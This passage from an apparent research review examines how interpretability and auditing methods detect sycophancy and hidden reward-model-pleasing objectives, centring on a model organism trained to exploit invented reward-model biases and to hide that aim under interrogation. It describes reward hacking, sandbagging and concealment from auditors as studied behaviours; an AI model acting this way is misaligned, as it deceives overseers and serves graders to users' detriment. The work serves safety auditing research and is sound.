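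Pandey's comparison of two versions of Llama shows that an auditor can learn little about how often a model agrees with wrong users by checking whether it has such a circuit. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with wrong users 39% of the time. After Meta updated the later stages of training, the resulting Llama-3.3-70B agreed only 3.5% of the time, yet the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51.

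Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, asked whether models use the same process to agree with a user who is wrong as with one who is right. Their prompts include a user's claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and they kept only questions that the model answers correctly on its own. They made contrastive vectors for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise of the user, mainly in Qwen3-30B-Instruct.

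In the early layers, the vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.99, so the model seemed to represent agreement in general. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to 0.07. In the middle layers, the vectors separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97, where AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The praise vector was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Adding the sycophantic agreement vector made the model accept more false claims but hardly changed its agreement with true ones. Steering with either of the other two vectors also changed mainly the behavior it represented.

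The two kinds of agreement differ only in whether the user is right, so the middle layers may be separating true claims from false ones, as the heads in Pandey's paper do. The steering results are some evidence against this, because a vector that only represented falsehood should also have made the model contradict users who were right.

Differences in labelling may also explain an apparent conflict between two of these papers. Genadi and colleagues found that their sycophancy direction had little in common with a known truthfulness direction (average cosine −0.22), and that steering towards truthfulness didn't stop the model from giving in. Pandey reports cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 between sycophancy and falsehood. But Genadi and colleagues labelled their examples by whether the model gave in, while Pandey labelled them by whether the user was wrong, and a model can represent the user's error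 whether or not it gives in.

No single one of these probes would detect every kind of sycophancy. Pandey found that some of the same attention heads were involved when the model responded to contested opinions with no correct answer, but they wrote in an almost perpendicular direction. A probe fitted to factual errors could therefore easily miss a model that flatters its users' political views.

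These studies include cases where pleasing the user differs from informing the user, but they lack a separate rater, which makes it hard to say why a model gives in. In the dialogues of Genadi and colleagues, Gemma's first answer was wrong nearly half the time, and the user's doubt led it to correct a mistake in 11% of all dialogues. It is sensible for a model that unreliable to treat doubt as evidence. To test for approval-seeking, researchers could keep the user's doubt fixed and vary whether a grader rewards agreement or accuracy. If the model gave in more often when the grader rewarded agreement, and the probe's output also rose, the probe would be tracking something about the grader.

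### The training signal

Other researchers have looked for the score itself. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*. They define a learned feedback pattern as a change in activations that results from training on feedback and improves the model's score. They wanted to measure how closely such patterns match the feedback. Their models had between 70 million and 2 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

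Some of the models learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Their reward was known exactly because it came from a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. Other models learned from pairs of answers to be helpful and harmless or, in a deliberately reversed version, to be toxic. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers that training had changed most and fitted probes to the autoencoders' outputs. For the film reviews, they made labels from triples such as "That movie was great", "okay" and "awful". The distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" gave the strength of the signal, and the researchers supplied the sign. For the other tasks, a language model rewrote existing answers to be better or worse.

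The probes told good from bad with at least 99.8% accuracy for all eight combinations of model and task, but they predicted the size of the reward poorly. On Kendall's tau, a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the best model scored 0.093. The other two scored 0.042 and 0.023, which are indistinguishable from zero. The probes usually got the sign of a word right, but one of them predicted −0.81 for "precious", which had a value of 2.7 in the word list.

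The near-perfect result probably owes more to how the answers were rewritten than to what the models learned from feedback. A probe that detects toxicity will separate toxic rewrites from polite ones, and language models represent toxicity before feedback training. The researchers compared their reward probes with a probe that had random weights, but to isolate what the feedback taught, they would have needed to probe the same models before that training. To test causation, they deleted autoencoder features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the film-review task. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model, from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and not at all in the third.

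Real human choices are much harder to predict from a model's internal states. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) used HH-RLHF, the dataset behind the helpful and harmless models of Marks and colleagues, but kept its original pairs of replies. A linear probe on the frozen model Ouro-2.6B-Thinking picked the reply that a person had preferred 61.5% of the time, and a small nonlinear network did so 64.9% of the time. Always picking the longer reply gives 51.8%. The models and probes differ from the earlier ones, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the labels seem the most likely reason for the gap.

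Kirin's first version reported 95.2% for a trained evaluator network and 84.5% for a linear probe. The evaluator compares two replies, and in the original test the preferred one always came first. The network had mostly learned to favour whichever reply was first. In a rerun, it scored 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with the order reversed. Averaging over both orders gives 64.7%. The linear probe's score was too high because its test examples came from the same pairs as its training examples. A second version of the paper fixed both mistakes but cut off the ends of long conversations, which removed the replies themselves and made some pairs identical. This made the linear probe's accuracy four to five points too low. All three mistakes are easy to make in an audit that compares preferred and rejected answers.

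Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a model's expectation of reward. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state s is the average final reward r the model will get if it continues from there, V(s) = E[r | s]. Here r is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted a small nonlinear probe to predict V from the activations. Its predictions hardly got worse when they removed inputs until fewer than 1% of the neurons remained. They call the remaining neurons "value neurons", after brain cells that encode how valuable something is.

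A second probe tracks surprises. If V(sₜ) is the value after paragraph t of the model's reasoning, then

δₜ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

is the change that the paragraph made, where γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. A useful step gives a positive δ and a mistake a negative one. The researchers found that a small set of "dopamine neurons" predicts δ. When they used this probe to choose among four candidate next steps in maths problems, average accuracy over three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random.

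Before the model has written anything, the value neurons are only modest predictors of whether it will succeed. Their AUROC averages 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. On the smallest model, question length is the better predictor.

To test the causal role of value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in one early layer at a time of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Averaged over four layers, accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, compared with 74.6% when they zeroed random neurons. In the one layer where they also tested factual recall, maths accuracy fell sharply while recall hardly changed. But impairing a model's reasoning doesn't show that the neurons represent reward. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons they selected may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and they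 call their evidence preliminary.

Even if the neurons do encode expected reward, this study can't distinguish "this answer will get full marks" from "this answer is right". It rewards correctness, which is also what the user wants, so the two always have the same labels. Programming problems with faulty tests could separate them. Researchers would fit the probe on problems with sound tests, then apply it to programs that pass the faulty tests but don't work. A high predicted value would suggest that the model represents what the grader will accept, while a low value would suggest that it represents whether the program is right. The experiments of Marks and colleagues have a similar limitation, because the feedback is the only standard and no user wants anything different.

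### Two things that resemble a model of the evaluator

Researchers can also probe for a reward model's preferences. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this called MRMBench. A typical reward model computes its score as r = h · w, where h is the activation at the end of the answer and w is a fixed set of weights. Huo and colleagues freeze the reward model and fit a classifier to h for each of six qualities, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity, using labels from two existing datasets of rated answers.

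On the easier version of the benchmark, the best reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 79.6%. The ordinary chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached 75.2%, so most of this information doesn't depend on training as a reward model. Some of the scores for complexity look suspicious, because five reward models, built on Llama, Mistral and Gemma, all got exactly 90.9%. They would get identical scores if the classifiers always gave the more common label.

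Such a probe examines the evaluator, while the audit is about a different model that the evaluator helped to train. The probe could still help an auditor guess which biases to look for. If a reward model represents verbosity very clearly, for example, the auditor might check whether the models trained on its scores are long-winded. But a reward model can represent verbosity without rewarding it. If the direction for verbosity is perpendicular to w, moving along it leaves r unchanged.

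The model's own preferences are the other signal that could be mistaken for a representation of what its evaluators want. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and had them choose one to do. They used these choices to calculate a score for each task, then fitted a linear probe to predict that score from the activation at the end of the task's prompt. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. They call the probe's direction the preference vector.

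Their text-only baseline is stronger than word counts. It is a probe on the output of a separate 8-billion-parameter model that encodes what a text is about. Probes on both studied models' own activations outperformed it. By default, harmful tasks scored well below harmless ones on both Gemma's preference vector and the baseline. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored higher than harmless ones on the preference vector but still lower on the baseline. The vector therefore seems to track how the current character values a task, not just the task's content.

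Steering gave the clearest causal result among the studies here. The researchers added the vector to the tokens of one task in a pair and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. Gemma's probability of choosing the first task ranged from about 0.01 to about 0.99, depending on the sign. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

So the model uses this representation, but it represents how attractive a task is to the model. Approval could be part of what makes a task attractive. A model that had learned to like whatever graders reward would also have a preference vector, and that vector would predict and control its choices just as well. Gilg and colleagues found that adding a sentence such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt shifts the vector's ratings of tasks about cheese, closely matching the shift in the model's choices. An auditor could use the same method, adding a sentence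 that says graders reward one task in a pair when the user has asked for the other.

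## The blind audit of a model trained to please reward models

None of the probes so far could be checked against a known answer. If a probe fires on a model that gives in to users, nobody can look up whether the model was seeking approval. Researchers can get around this by training a "model organism", a model with a known flaw, and asking people who don't know the flaw to find it.

In a March 2025 Anthropic study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it, and to hide this when questioned. They called the trait reward-model sycophancy. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. (A different Marks led the 2023 work on learned feedback patterns.)

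In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released it with its training data so that outsiders could work with it. Marks and Treutlein worked on both versions.

### Planting the objective

Both versions started from invented documents about a fictional academic paper attributed to researchers at Oxford. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are silly, such as preferences for chocolate in any recipe, numbers with at least one decimal place, film recommendations, and reminders to vote. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) quotes more of them, including a dislike of English loanwords in Hindi answers and a preference for adding, in parentheses, the population of any country mentioned. Others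 could do real harm, such as a dislike of health answers that tell the user to see a doctor.

Sheshadri and colleagues first trained Llama to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining, a stage they call mid-training. This is a form of synthetic document finetuning, which other researchers have used to change what a model believes about its grader. By the end of this stage, the model had learned about the biases but had not yet been rewarded for acting on them.

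In the next stage, the mid-trained model wrote six answers to each of a large set of chat prompts. For four of them, a system prompt told the model that it was in training and that its goal was to maximise the reward model's score. The researchers also wrote the opening of the model's private plan, which said that it would exploit the biases from the Oxford study. They then discarded the plan and kept the answer. The model wrote the other two answers without the system prompt or the prewritten opening. A language model classifier counted the biases that each answer had an opportunity to apply and did apply, and this count was the reward.

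The researchers paired the two highest-scoring answers to each prompt with the two lowest-scoring ones, and trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where π is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and β is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The original had gone through supervised finetuning (imitating example answers) and then reinforcement learning at this stage. So the copy's training didn't involve a reward model at all, only a list of things that reward models supposedly like and a classifier that checked answers against it.

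At this stage, the researchers held out five of the 52 biases by removing every example in which one of the five applied or could have applied. This left 46 biases for training. The remaining one seems to be the bias they saved for the last stage. According to that bias, reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour.

In that last stage, Claude played an interrogator. It thought up ways to make the model reveal its objective and turned each idea into a conversation. Sometimes it could write the first words of the model's reply, and sometimes it knew the biases. The model answered both with and without an instruction to lie about its motives. Another round of DPO then trained the model to prefer answers that concealed the objective.

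In one conversation, the user asked the model to explain photosynthesis and then critique its own answer. The model gave the efficiency of the process as 3.5%, "or roughly 1:28 odds", and ended by recommending documentaries. When the user asked why, the model before its last stage of training attributed both quirks to biases in reward models and cited the Oxford study. After that stage, it replied that odds are simply a helpful way of expressing probabilities. In 100 new interrogations, the trained model almost never mentioned reward-model biases, even when the interrogator knew the secret.

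### Habit or aim

A model could put chocolate in soup because training rewarded chocolate. As in Turner's argument about habits, it wouldn't need to represent a reward model to do this. The five held-out biases are meant to rule out this explanation.

One held-out bias in the original was a preference for poems followed by an extra rhyme about the poem itself. Later training never rewarded these rhymes, but the model wrote more of them as it learned to act on the other biases, according to an article on the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. Chocolate and extra rhymes have very little in common except that reward models prefer both, according to the Oxford documents. If rewarding one makes the other more frequent, training has probably strengthened something that connects them.

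The copy passed the same test. Sheshadri and colleagues picked five trained biases and the five held-out ones, and had Claude write 100 prompts for each in which applying the bias would be plainly wrong. Examples in their instructions include a request for Caesar salad dressing and a question about home remedies from someone who has been vomiting blood for two days. DPO made the model exploit both groups of biases more often, and training it not to confess left the rate about as high.

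The result depends on the training method. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the trained biases more than before but the held-out biases less. They suspect that their filter missed some examples where a held-out bias could have applied but didn't. Imitating those examples would teach the model to leave the bias out. DPO wouldn't, because it trains on the difference between two answers, and neither answer applies the bias. If that's right, the same data can produce either a collection of quirks or a more general tendency, and an auditor who saw only the trained quirks would have trouble telling which one the model had.

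It's also unclear what the model learned that generalizes to the held-out preferences. The documents describe all 52 preferences together, including the held-out ones. A model that had learned "do what's on the Oxford list" would pass the held-out test even if it had no goal of pleasing reward models. To distinguish these two explanations, researchers need to test a preference that isn't on the list and vary who holds it.

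Sheshadri and colleagues tried this by giving the model several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points. In some versions the preference belonged to a reward model, and in others to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. They then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer followed the preference. Over training, the gap between reward models and other evaluators grew by 11 percentage points in the original Haiku model, but only slightly in the Llama copy, where the confidence intervals largely overlapped. This is some evidence that the original aims at reward models in particular, but there is very little evidence that the copy does.

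Hoffend, in *When are concealment features learned*, also looked for such a preference in the copy and found none. The prompts attributed new preferences to reward models, peer reviewers or ordinary readers. The answers matched the stated preference 80.0% of the time for reward models and for peer reviewers, and 78.4% of the time for ordinary readers. This measurement is too blunt to prove that the copy treats all evaluators alike.

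Each evaluator had 750 answers, 150 for each of five preferences, and 80.0% is exactly 600 of them. Four checks that always passed and a fifth that always failed would give the same score. The checks in Hoffend's code are loose enough to make this plausible. Any answer with more than three line breaks counts as using bullet points, and any answer containing the digits "18" counts as mentioning a historical figure. Many answers would pass these checks even if nobody had stated a preference. The code also feeds the model plain text without chat formatting, and that formatting mattered a great deal in the original model.

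### Inside the original model

The Transformer Circuits Thread article contains the best evidence that the original model uses a representation of reward models. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that also helps trace how features in one layer affect later ones. They trained it on data that included the invented documents but no chats. One of its features was active almost only on text about the Oxford study and the biases it describes.

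They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements in chat format. The feature was active on all 100. When they removed the formatting, the feature was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Training had apparently tied the idea of reward-model biases to the role of the assistant, whatever the conversation was about.

To see whether the model used this feature and several related ones, the researchers suppressed them in three conversations.

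| Conversation | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| One-line poem, at the point where an extra rhyme could begin | About 48% chance of the extra rhyme (held-out bias) | About 12% |
| List of law schools | 42% of endings say to call 911 (held-out), 56% say to vote (trained) | 6% and 0% |
| Best ingredient for soup, in one word | "Chocolate" (trained) | "Vegetables" |

In the soup example, the researchers found only a weak path from the reward-model features to the word "chocolate". Stronger paths ran directly to the word from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs. The researchers conclude that training had hardwired chocolate into recipes as well as strengthening the general tendency to please reward models. The soup answer is therefore largely a learned response to recipes, while the extra rhyme depends much more on the representation of reward models.

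These interventions show that the model uses its representation of the reward model, in the sense distinguished earlier from carrying and exploiting it. The answers also serve the supposed reward model to the user's detriment, so the case for exploitation is about as strong here as anywhere in this literature. However, the article warns that its examples are ones where the method worked. An auditor also can't use a feature that is active in every chat to identify bad answers, since it is active for good ones too.

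### What the four teams found

Three of the four teams identified the objective, according to *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*, a summary from the United Nations University. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its replies, with no access to the training data or the model's internals.

Sparse autoencoders helped the successful teams connect the odd behaviour with its source. According to UNU, auditors found features related to reward-model biases and traced them to the invented documents, in some cases where semantic search (which matches passages by meaning instead of exact words) had failed. In other cases, searching the data worked about as well as the autoencoders. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes the teams' success largely to having samples of the data.

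Four teams are too few to determine which tool mattered. The losing team lacked access to both the training data and the model's internals, so we can't tell from its failure which of the two it needed. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one. The teams presumably also differed in skill.

AI agents can play the game many times without remembering the answer, which gets around some of this. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic reports that a single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the percentages may overstate how well the agents audit.

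A further result from the same line of work suggests that the autoencoder contributed less than it appeared to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that agents could win with an autoencoder whose training data included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The autoencoder, they suggest, may just be a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents. In their own version of the game, agents that had no interpretability tools and could only search the pretraining data often guessed a search term like "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

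Guessing that reward models are involved is still the hard part, because an auditor who sees chocolate in a soup recipe has no particular reason to search for them. A feature that is active on both the recipe and the Oxford documents could suggest the connection, and the human teams may have found such a feature with the autoencoders.

### Questioning the copy from other angles

Training a model not to confess teaches it to avoid confessing when it answers as the assistant. Marks and Treutlein's team had tried to get around this by having the model write something other than the assistant's replies. In user persona sampling, the model writes what the user would say next. In third-person sampling, it continues a text about an assistant, for example one that mentions the assistant adding chocolate to recipes and stops just before giving the root cause.

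Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in the original model, user persona sampling revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples and third-person sampling did so in 11.4%. They also ran each technique 100 times on every training stage of the copy. Both techniques worked after mid-training and after the preference training, with third-person sampling working better. After the training against confession, both rates fell to nearly zero, and the model continued the third-person text about chocolate with a vague explanation about optimising for user satisfaction.

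The difference between the two models is real for third-person sampling. If the copy leaked at the original's rate of 11.4%, the chance of seeing no leaks in 100 samples would be less than one in 100,000. For user persona sampling, where the original's rate was 1.2%, that chance is about 30% (0.988¹⁰⁰), so a test of this size can't show that the copy leaks less often. The third-person result is most likely due to the copy's dedicated interrogation training, which seems to have carried over to kinds of prompt it didn't include.

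However, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, got the copy to describe 16 of its 52 biases, though never the aim behind them. The biases are also fairly visible in its answers. In a test reported in *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), an unmodified Llama flagged 46.1% of the biased answers from the text alone.

### Feature 30277

Sheshadri and colleagues also analyzed the copy's activations with a public sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model. The autoencoder's training data did not include the invented documents. They ran the copy on the prompts from the preference training, recorded the activations at the token that opens the assistant's turn, and summed each feature's activity. They then examined the 20 features with the highest totals.

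One of them, number 30277, is active in chats where the model applies a bias, such as adding a population in parentheses, a needless decimal, a film recommendation or a reminder to vote. It is also active in the invented documents where they mention the Oxford study or describe the biases. Sheshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has connected these behaviors with what it read about reward models.

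In some of these cases, the feature may be active only because the text is technical or about machine learning. In ordinary chats with the original Llama, it is active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, and on text about machine learning. Decimals and population figures look technical, and the invented documents are about machine learning. Film recommendations and reminders to vote don't fit this explanation, so it probably doesn't cover every case. Running the original Llama on the same biased answers would help test it. If the feature were just as active there, it would be responding to the text and not to anything the model had learned about reward models.

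The researchers also knew what they were looking for when they went through the 20 features. An auditor who didn't would have found a feature whose typical examples are about chemistry, and might well have moved on. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team, since they didn't run a blind game on the copy. They also report no steering with the feature, so the evidence shows that the model carries some link between the biases and the documents, but not that it uses that link. The experiments that showed use suppressed different features in the original model.

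Hoffend's earlier post, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, examined how the model hides its objective instead of how it exploits reward models. It compared 3,573 pairs of answers to the same prompts, where one answer conceals the objective and the other admits it, and found 43 features reliably more active on the concealing answers. Two of the clearest respond to praise for the question and to stock phrases about being an AI language model. Both are common in evasive answers, so these features may be detecting the wording rather than the concealment, much as a probe for sycophancy can detect apologies.

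In the follow-up, Hoffend compared the stages of training and concluded that the features for deflecting questions appear only after the training against confession. For the praise feature, the difference between concealing and admitting answers was about zero after mid-training and after preference training, then rose to 0.040. But the earlier post gives a difference of 0.020 for the original Llama, before any of this training. The feature seems to have stopped distinguishing the answers and then started again, which doesn't fit the simple account that the last stage created it.

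### An objective that someone had written down

Both versions of the model learned their objective from documents that name reward models and describe what they score highly. The game shows that auditors can find an objective that the training data describes in plain English. It doesn't show whether they could find one in a model that learned to exploit its evaluator from reward alone.

Suppose raters consistently prefer long, confident answers, and a model learns to pad its answers. The training data would contain prompts, answers and scores, but no text explaining that padding raises scores. A search for "reward model" would find nothing useful. The model might still represent what its raters like, but perhaps as a combination of length and tone features that nobody would recognise as representing a rater.

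The planted version may also be easier to audit for other reasons. Kocher and colleagues cite an argument that narrowly finetuned models are unrealistically easy to detect, because the training leaves traces even on unrelated text. When they compared the copy's word predictions with the original Llama's on ordinary text, "chocolate" and "Kotlin" were among the words that had gained most. In the AuditBench collection, Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations of the behaviour.

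But real pretraining data also contains plenty of discussion of reward hacking and reward model biases, so a real model could connect its habits with that discussion much as the planted one did. The planted model had also practiced intensively at resisting interrogation, which an ordinary model that had drifted into flattery wouldn't have done. Kocher and colleagues point out that not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of work. It seems reasonable to treat the game as a test that a good auditing method should pass, while expecting some methods that pass it to fail on objectives nobody wrote down.

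### The missing harmless twin

The four teams investigated only one model, and they had good reason to suspect something was wrong with it. They had no comparison model that had learned about the same biases but didn't act on them, so we can't estimate how often an audit would flag a harmless model.

Other games have included harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) asked auditors to find models that underperform on purpose. Its trial round mixed two such models with three unmodified ones. In the final game, the harmless models had distracting quirks, which makes false accusations harder to avoid. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly.

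For reward-model sycophancy, the mid-trained checkpoint is the obvious candidate. It was trained on the documents but hasn't been through the preference training, and it is public.

| Version of the copy | Trained biases | Held-out biases | Mentions biases under interrogation |
|---|---|---|---|
| After mid-training | Baseline | Baseline, but above zero | Yes |
| After preference training (DPO) | Higher | Higher | Yes |
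| After training against confession | Still higher than baseline | Still higher than baseline | Almost never |

The last column gives a reason to doubt that a confession proves a model has an objective. Sheshadri and colleagues say the mid-trained model reveals its objective when interrogated, but they measure this by counting mentions of reward-model biases. A model that had only read about the biases could also mention them when trying to explain an odd answer. Such a model could also have a feature that is active on the Oxford study. An audit that relied on either kind of evidence might well reach the same verdict on the mid-trained checkpoint as on the finished model.

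It is hard to say whether that verdict would be wrong, because the checkpoint isn't clearly harmless. It must already exploit some held-out biases, since imitation training lowered the rate. It may have learned this from the documents, but some of it may be ordinary behaviour. The classifier counts several biases as applied when an answer merely lacks something, such as a loanword or a semicolon, as many normal answers do. Running the original Llama on the same prompts would show how much of the behaviour is ordinary. The checkpoint also hasn't been trained against confession, so a difference between it and the finished model could come from the hiding as easily as from the exploiting.

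A better twin would be trained on the same documents and get the same interrogation training, but the preference training in between would favour whichever answer served the user. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the existing data would be quicker, but it could teach the model to avoid whatever reward models rate highly. Its answers would then still depend on what it had learned about reward models.

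A second comparison model would get the original preference training but not the documents. It would probably learn to add chocolate and decimals without having read that reward models like them. If feature 30277 were also active on its answers, the feature would be tracking the quirks themselves. And if auditors concluded that this model was trying to please reward models, they would have mistaken a set of habits for a representation of the evaluator.

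## What later auditing tools recover from models with planted objectives

An auditor who investigates the model from the blind audit might discover that it puts chocolate in soup. With more work, the auditor might notice that many of its habits relate to AI, or realise that it does whatever it believes reward models score highly. Knowing the objective is far more useful than knowing the habits, because it lets the auditor predict how the model will handle untested requests. Researchers have since tried newer tools on this model and its open copy, and most of them recover habits.

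### An adapter that makes models describe themselves

Dietz and colleagues questioned the copy directly with a set of auditing prompts, and 0% of its responses disclosed reward hacking.

Shenoy and colleagues had more success with an "introspection adapter". An adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers can attach to a model without changing the original ones. To make one that produces self-descriptions, they first finetuned Llama 3.3 70B into about 600 variants, each with a known behaviour. One variant, for example, adds mistakes when a user asks it to fix spelling. Then they trained a single adapter on all the variants together, minimising the average of

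−log p(yᵢ | x; M + Δᵢ + A)

Here M is the original Llama, Δᵢ is the change that gave variant i its behaviour, and A is the adapter. The question x is general, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and yᵢ is a true answer for that variant. Training changes only A. The same adapter has to produce a different answer for each variant, so it can't do well by memorising one answer and has to use whatever Δᵢ changed. A further round of DPO trains the adapter to prefer accurate reports over invented ones. Researchers can then attach it to other models finetuned from the same Llama, including the copy.

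Across 100 general questions, the copy reported having 2 of its 52 biases without the adapter and 16 with it, including one held-out bias. It never reported optimising for reward-model scores.

Shenoy and colleagues point out that the adapter had learned to report one behaviour per model, so it had no practice at naming a cause behind dozens of them. The copy may also have no underlying aim to report. If it learned only the items on the Oxford list, a description of its habits would be truthful and complete. Training an adapter for the original Haiku model, where the evidence of an aim is better, would help to distinguish these explanations.

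The adapter seems to bring out information that the models already contain. One variant of a smaller model, Qwen3 14B, added a safety label to every sentence. Words related to this behavior were already detectable in its middle layers without an adapter, but they lasted to the final layer only when an adapter was attached. Even adding one fixed vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports.

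The adapter also produces false reports. Shenoy and colleagues found that models without the behaviours from the adapter's training often claim to have them, especially the original Llama. In a separate test on models that comply with encrypted harmful requests, one common false report was that the model discourages people from seeking emergency medical care. The copy has a bias against health answers that tell the user to see a doctor, so an invented report like this could match it by luck. Most of the other biases are too peculiar for an invented report to match. An adapter report is best treated as a lead, which an auditor can check against the model's behaviour, for example by asking for a soup recipe if the report describes a bias in recipes.

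### The words that training made more likely

Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, doesn't ask the model anything. It compares the model's word predictions with those of the version before finetuning. A language model gives every token v a score, called a logit, for how well it would continue a text x. The difference

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_finetuned(x) − ℓᵛ_original(x)

is positive if finetuning made v more likely to come next, relative to the alternatives. The researchers take the first T tokens of each of N ordinary web texts, and at every position they note the K tokens with the largest Δ. Then they count how often each token makes the list:

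s(v) = number of positions at which v is among the top K

The method returns the tokens with the highest counts. Kocher and colleagues suggest a K of 100 and 1,000 texts with 30 positions each, which gives 30,000 lists to count over. Rare words can rank highly even if the model would almost never write them, because the method measures changes in the scores rather than the model's output.

On the copy, "AI" ranked first, appearing on the list at 60.6% of positions in text unrelated to the invented documents. "Kotlin" appeared at 14.9% and "chocolate" at 12.5%. Overall, the researchers found tokens related to about a third of the 52 biases. Among other texts, school maths problems produced "odds", which matches the habit of restating probabilities as odds, and multilingual text produced colour words, which match a held-out bias about answers in Spanish.

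Kocher and colleagues take the prominence of "AI" as a sign that the method finds the common theme as well as individual biases, but the theme it points to is very broad. The invented documents are all about AI, and a model trained on documents about AI regulation might well produce the same top token. None of the 52 top tokens they list for web text is "reward", "score" or "preference". An auditor would still have to think of reward models, which was the hard part of the blind audit.

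The researchers also had the list of biases in front of them when they matched tokens to biases. "Aluminum", "iron" and "copper" fit a bias towards quoting the atomic number of any element mentioned, but someone without the list might have guessed that the model had been trained on a lot of text about metals. The comparison is also with the original Llama, so a token could be prominent because the copy was trained on documents about a bias or because it learned to act on that bias. Comparing the finished copy with the mid-trained checkpoint would separate these two explanations, since both versions were trained on the documents.

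### A tool that sometimes finds the objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents investigating the original Haiku model identified the root cause of its behaviour more often with natural language autoencoders than with other tools. The agents could succeed even when they had no access to the documents that planted the objective and the autoencoder had not been trained on them. This is an advance on the sparse autoencoders in the earlier game, which helped only if their training data included those documents.

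The success rates are still low. MindStudio's *An NLA-Equipped Auditor Found Hidden Model Motivations 12–15% of the Time* reports that agents without the autoencoders succeeded less than 3% of the time. If each attempt independently had a 12% chance of success, a developer who ran 20 agents would have a 92% chance of getting the right objective from at least one. But up to 19 of the answers would be wrong, and the developer would need some way to tell which were right.

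The output format probably matters. A full sentence can mention both a reward model and what it supposedly likes, but Diff Mining returns single tokens, and the adapter was rewarded during training for describing one behaviour at a time.

### Whether the copy treats reward models differently

In the independent analysis of the copy's training stages, the features for deflecting questions seemed to appear only after the training against confession. Another feature that the researcher followed differed most between concealing and admitting answers after mid-training, by 0.049. The difference was 0.005 after preference training and 0.017 at the end. An auditor who took this feature as a sign of hiding would therefore have been most suspicious of a version that still talked freely about the biases when interrogated.

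The method makes this result less surprising. The researcher fed the same prewritten answers through each version of the model and averaged the activations over each answer. The measurements therefore describe how a model processes evasive text, which may have little to do with what happens inside it when it generates an evasive answer itself. The differences also disappeared when the text included the rest of the conversation.

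The same researcher's other test found that the copy followed a stated preference about equally often for reward models, peer reviewers and ordinary readers. Even with stricter checks, this design couldn't settle whether the copy represents evaluators separately, because each prompt states one preference and no conflicting one. A model with no concept of an evaluator would follow the preference like any other instruction. A model that puts reward models' preferences above everyone else's would follow it too, since it has no reason to refuse a reader bullet points. A prompt saying that reward models prefer bullet points and readers prefer paragraphs could distinguish the two models.

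The test could also miss a small difference. With 750 answers for each evaluator, a gap would have to reach about 4 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, and probably more, because the answers came from only 15 prompts, repeated 50 times each.

### Many models and many tools

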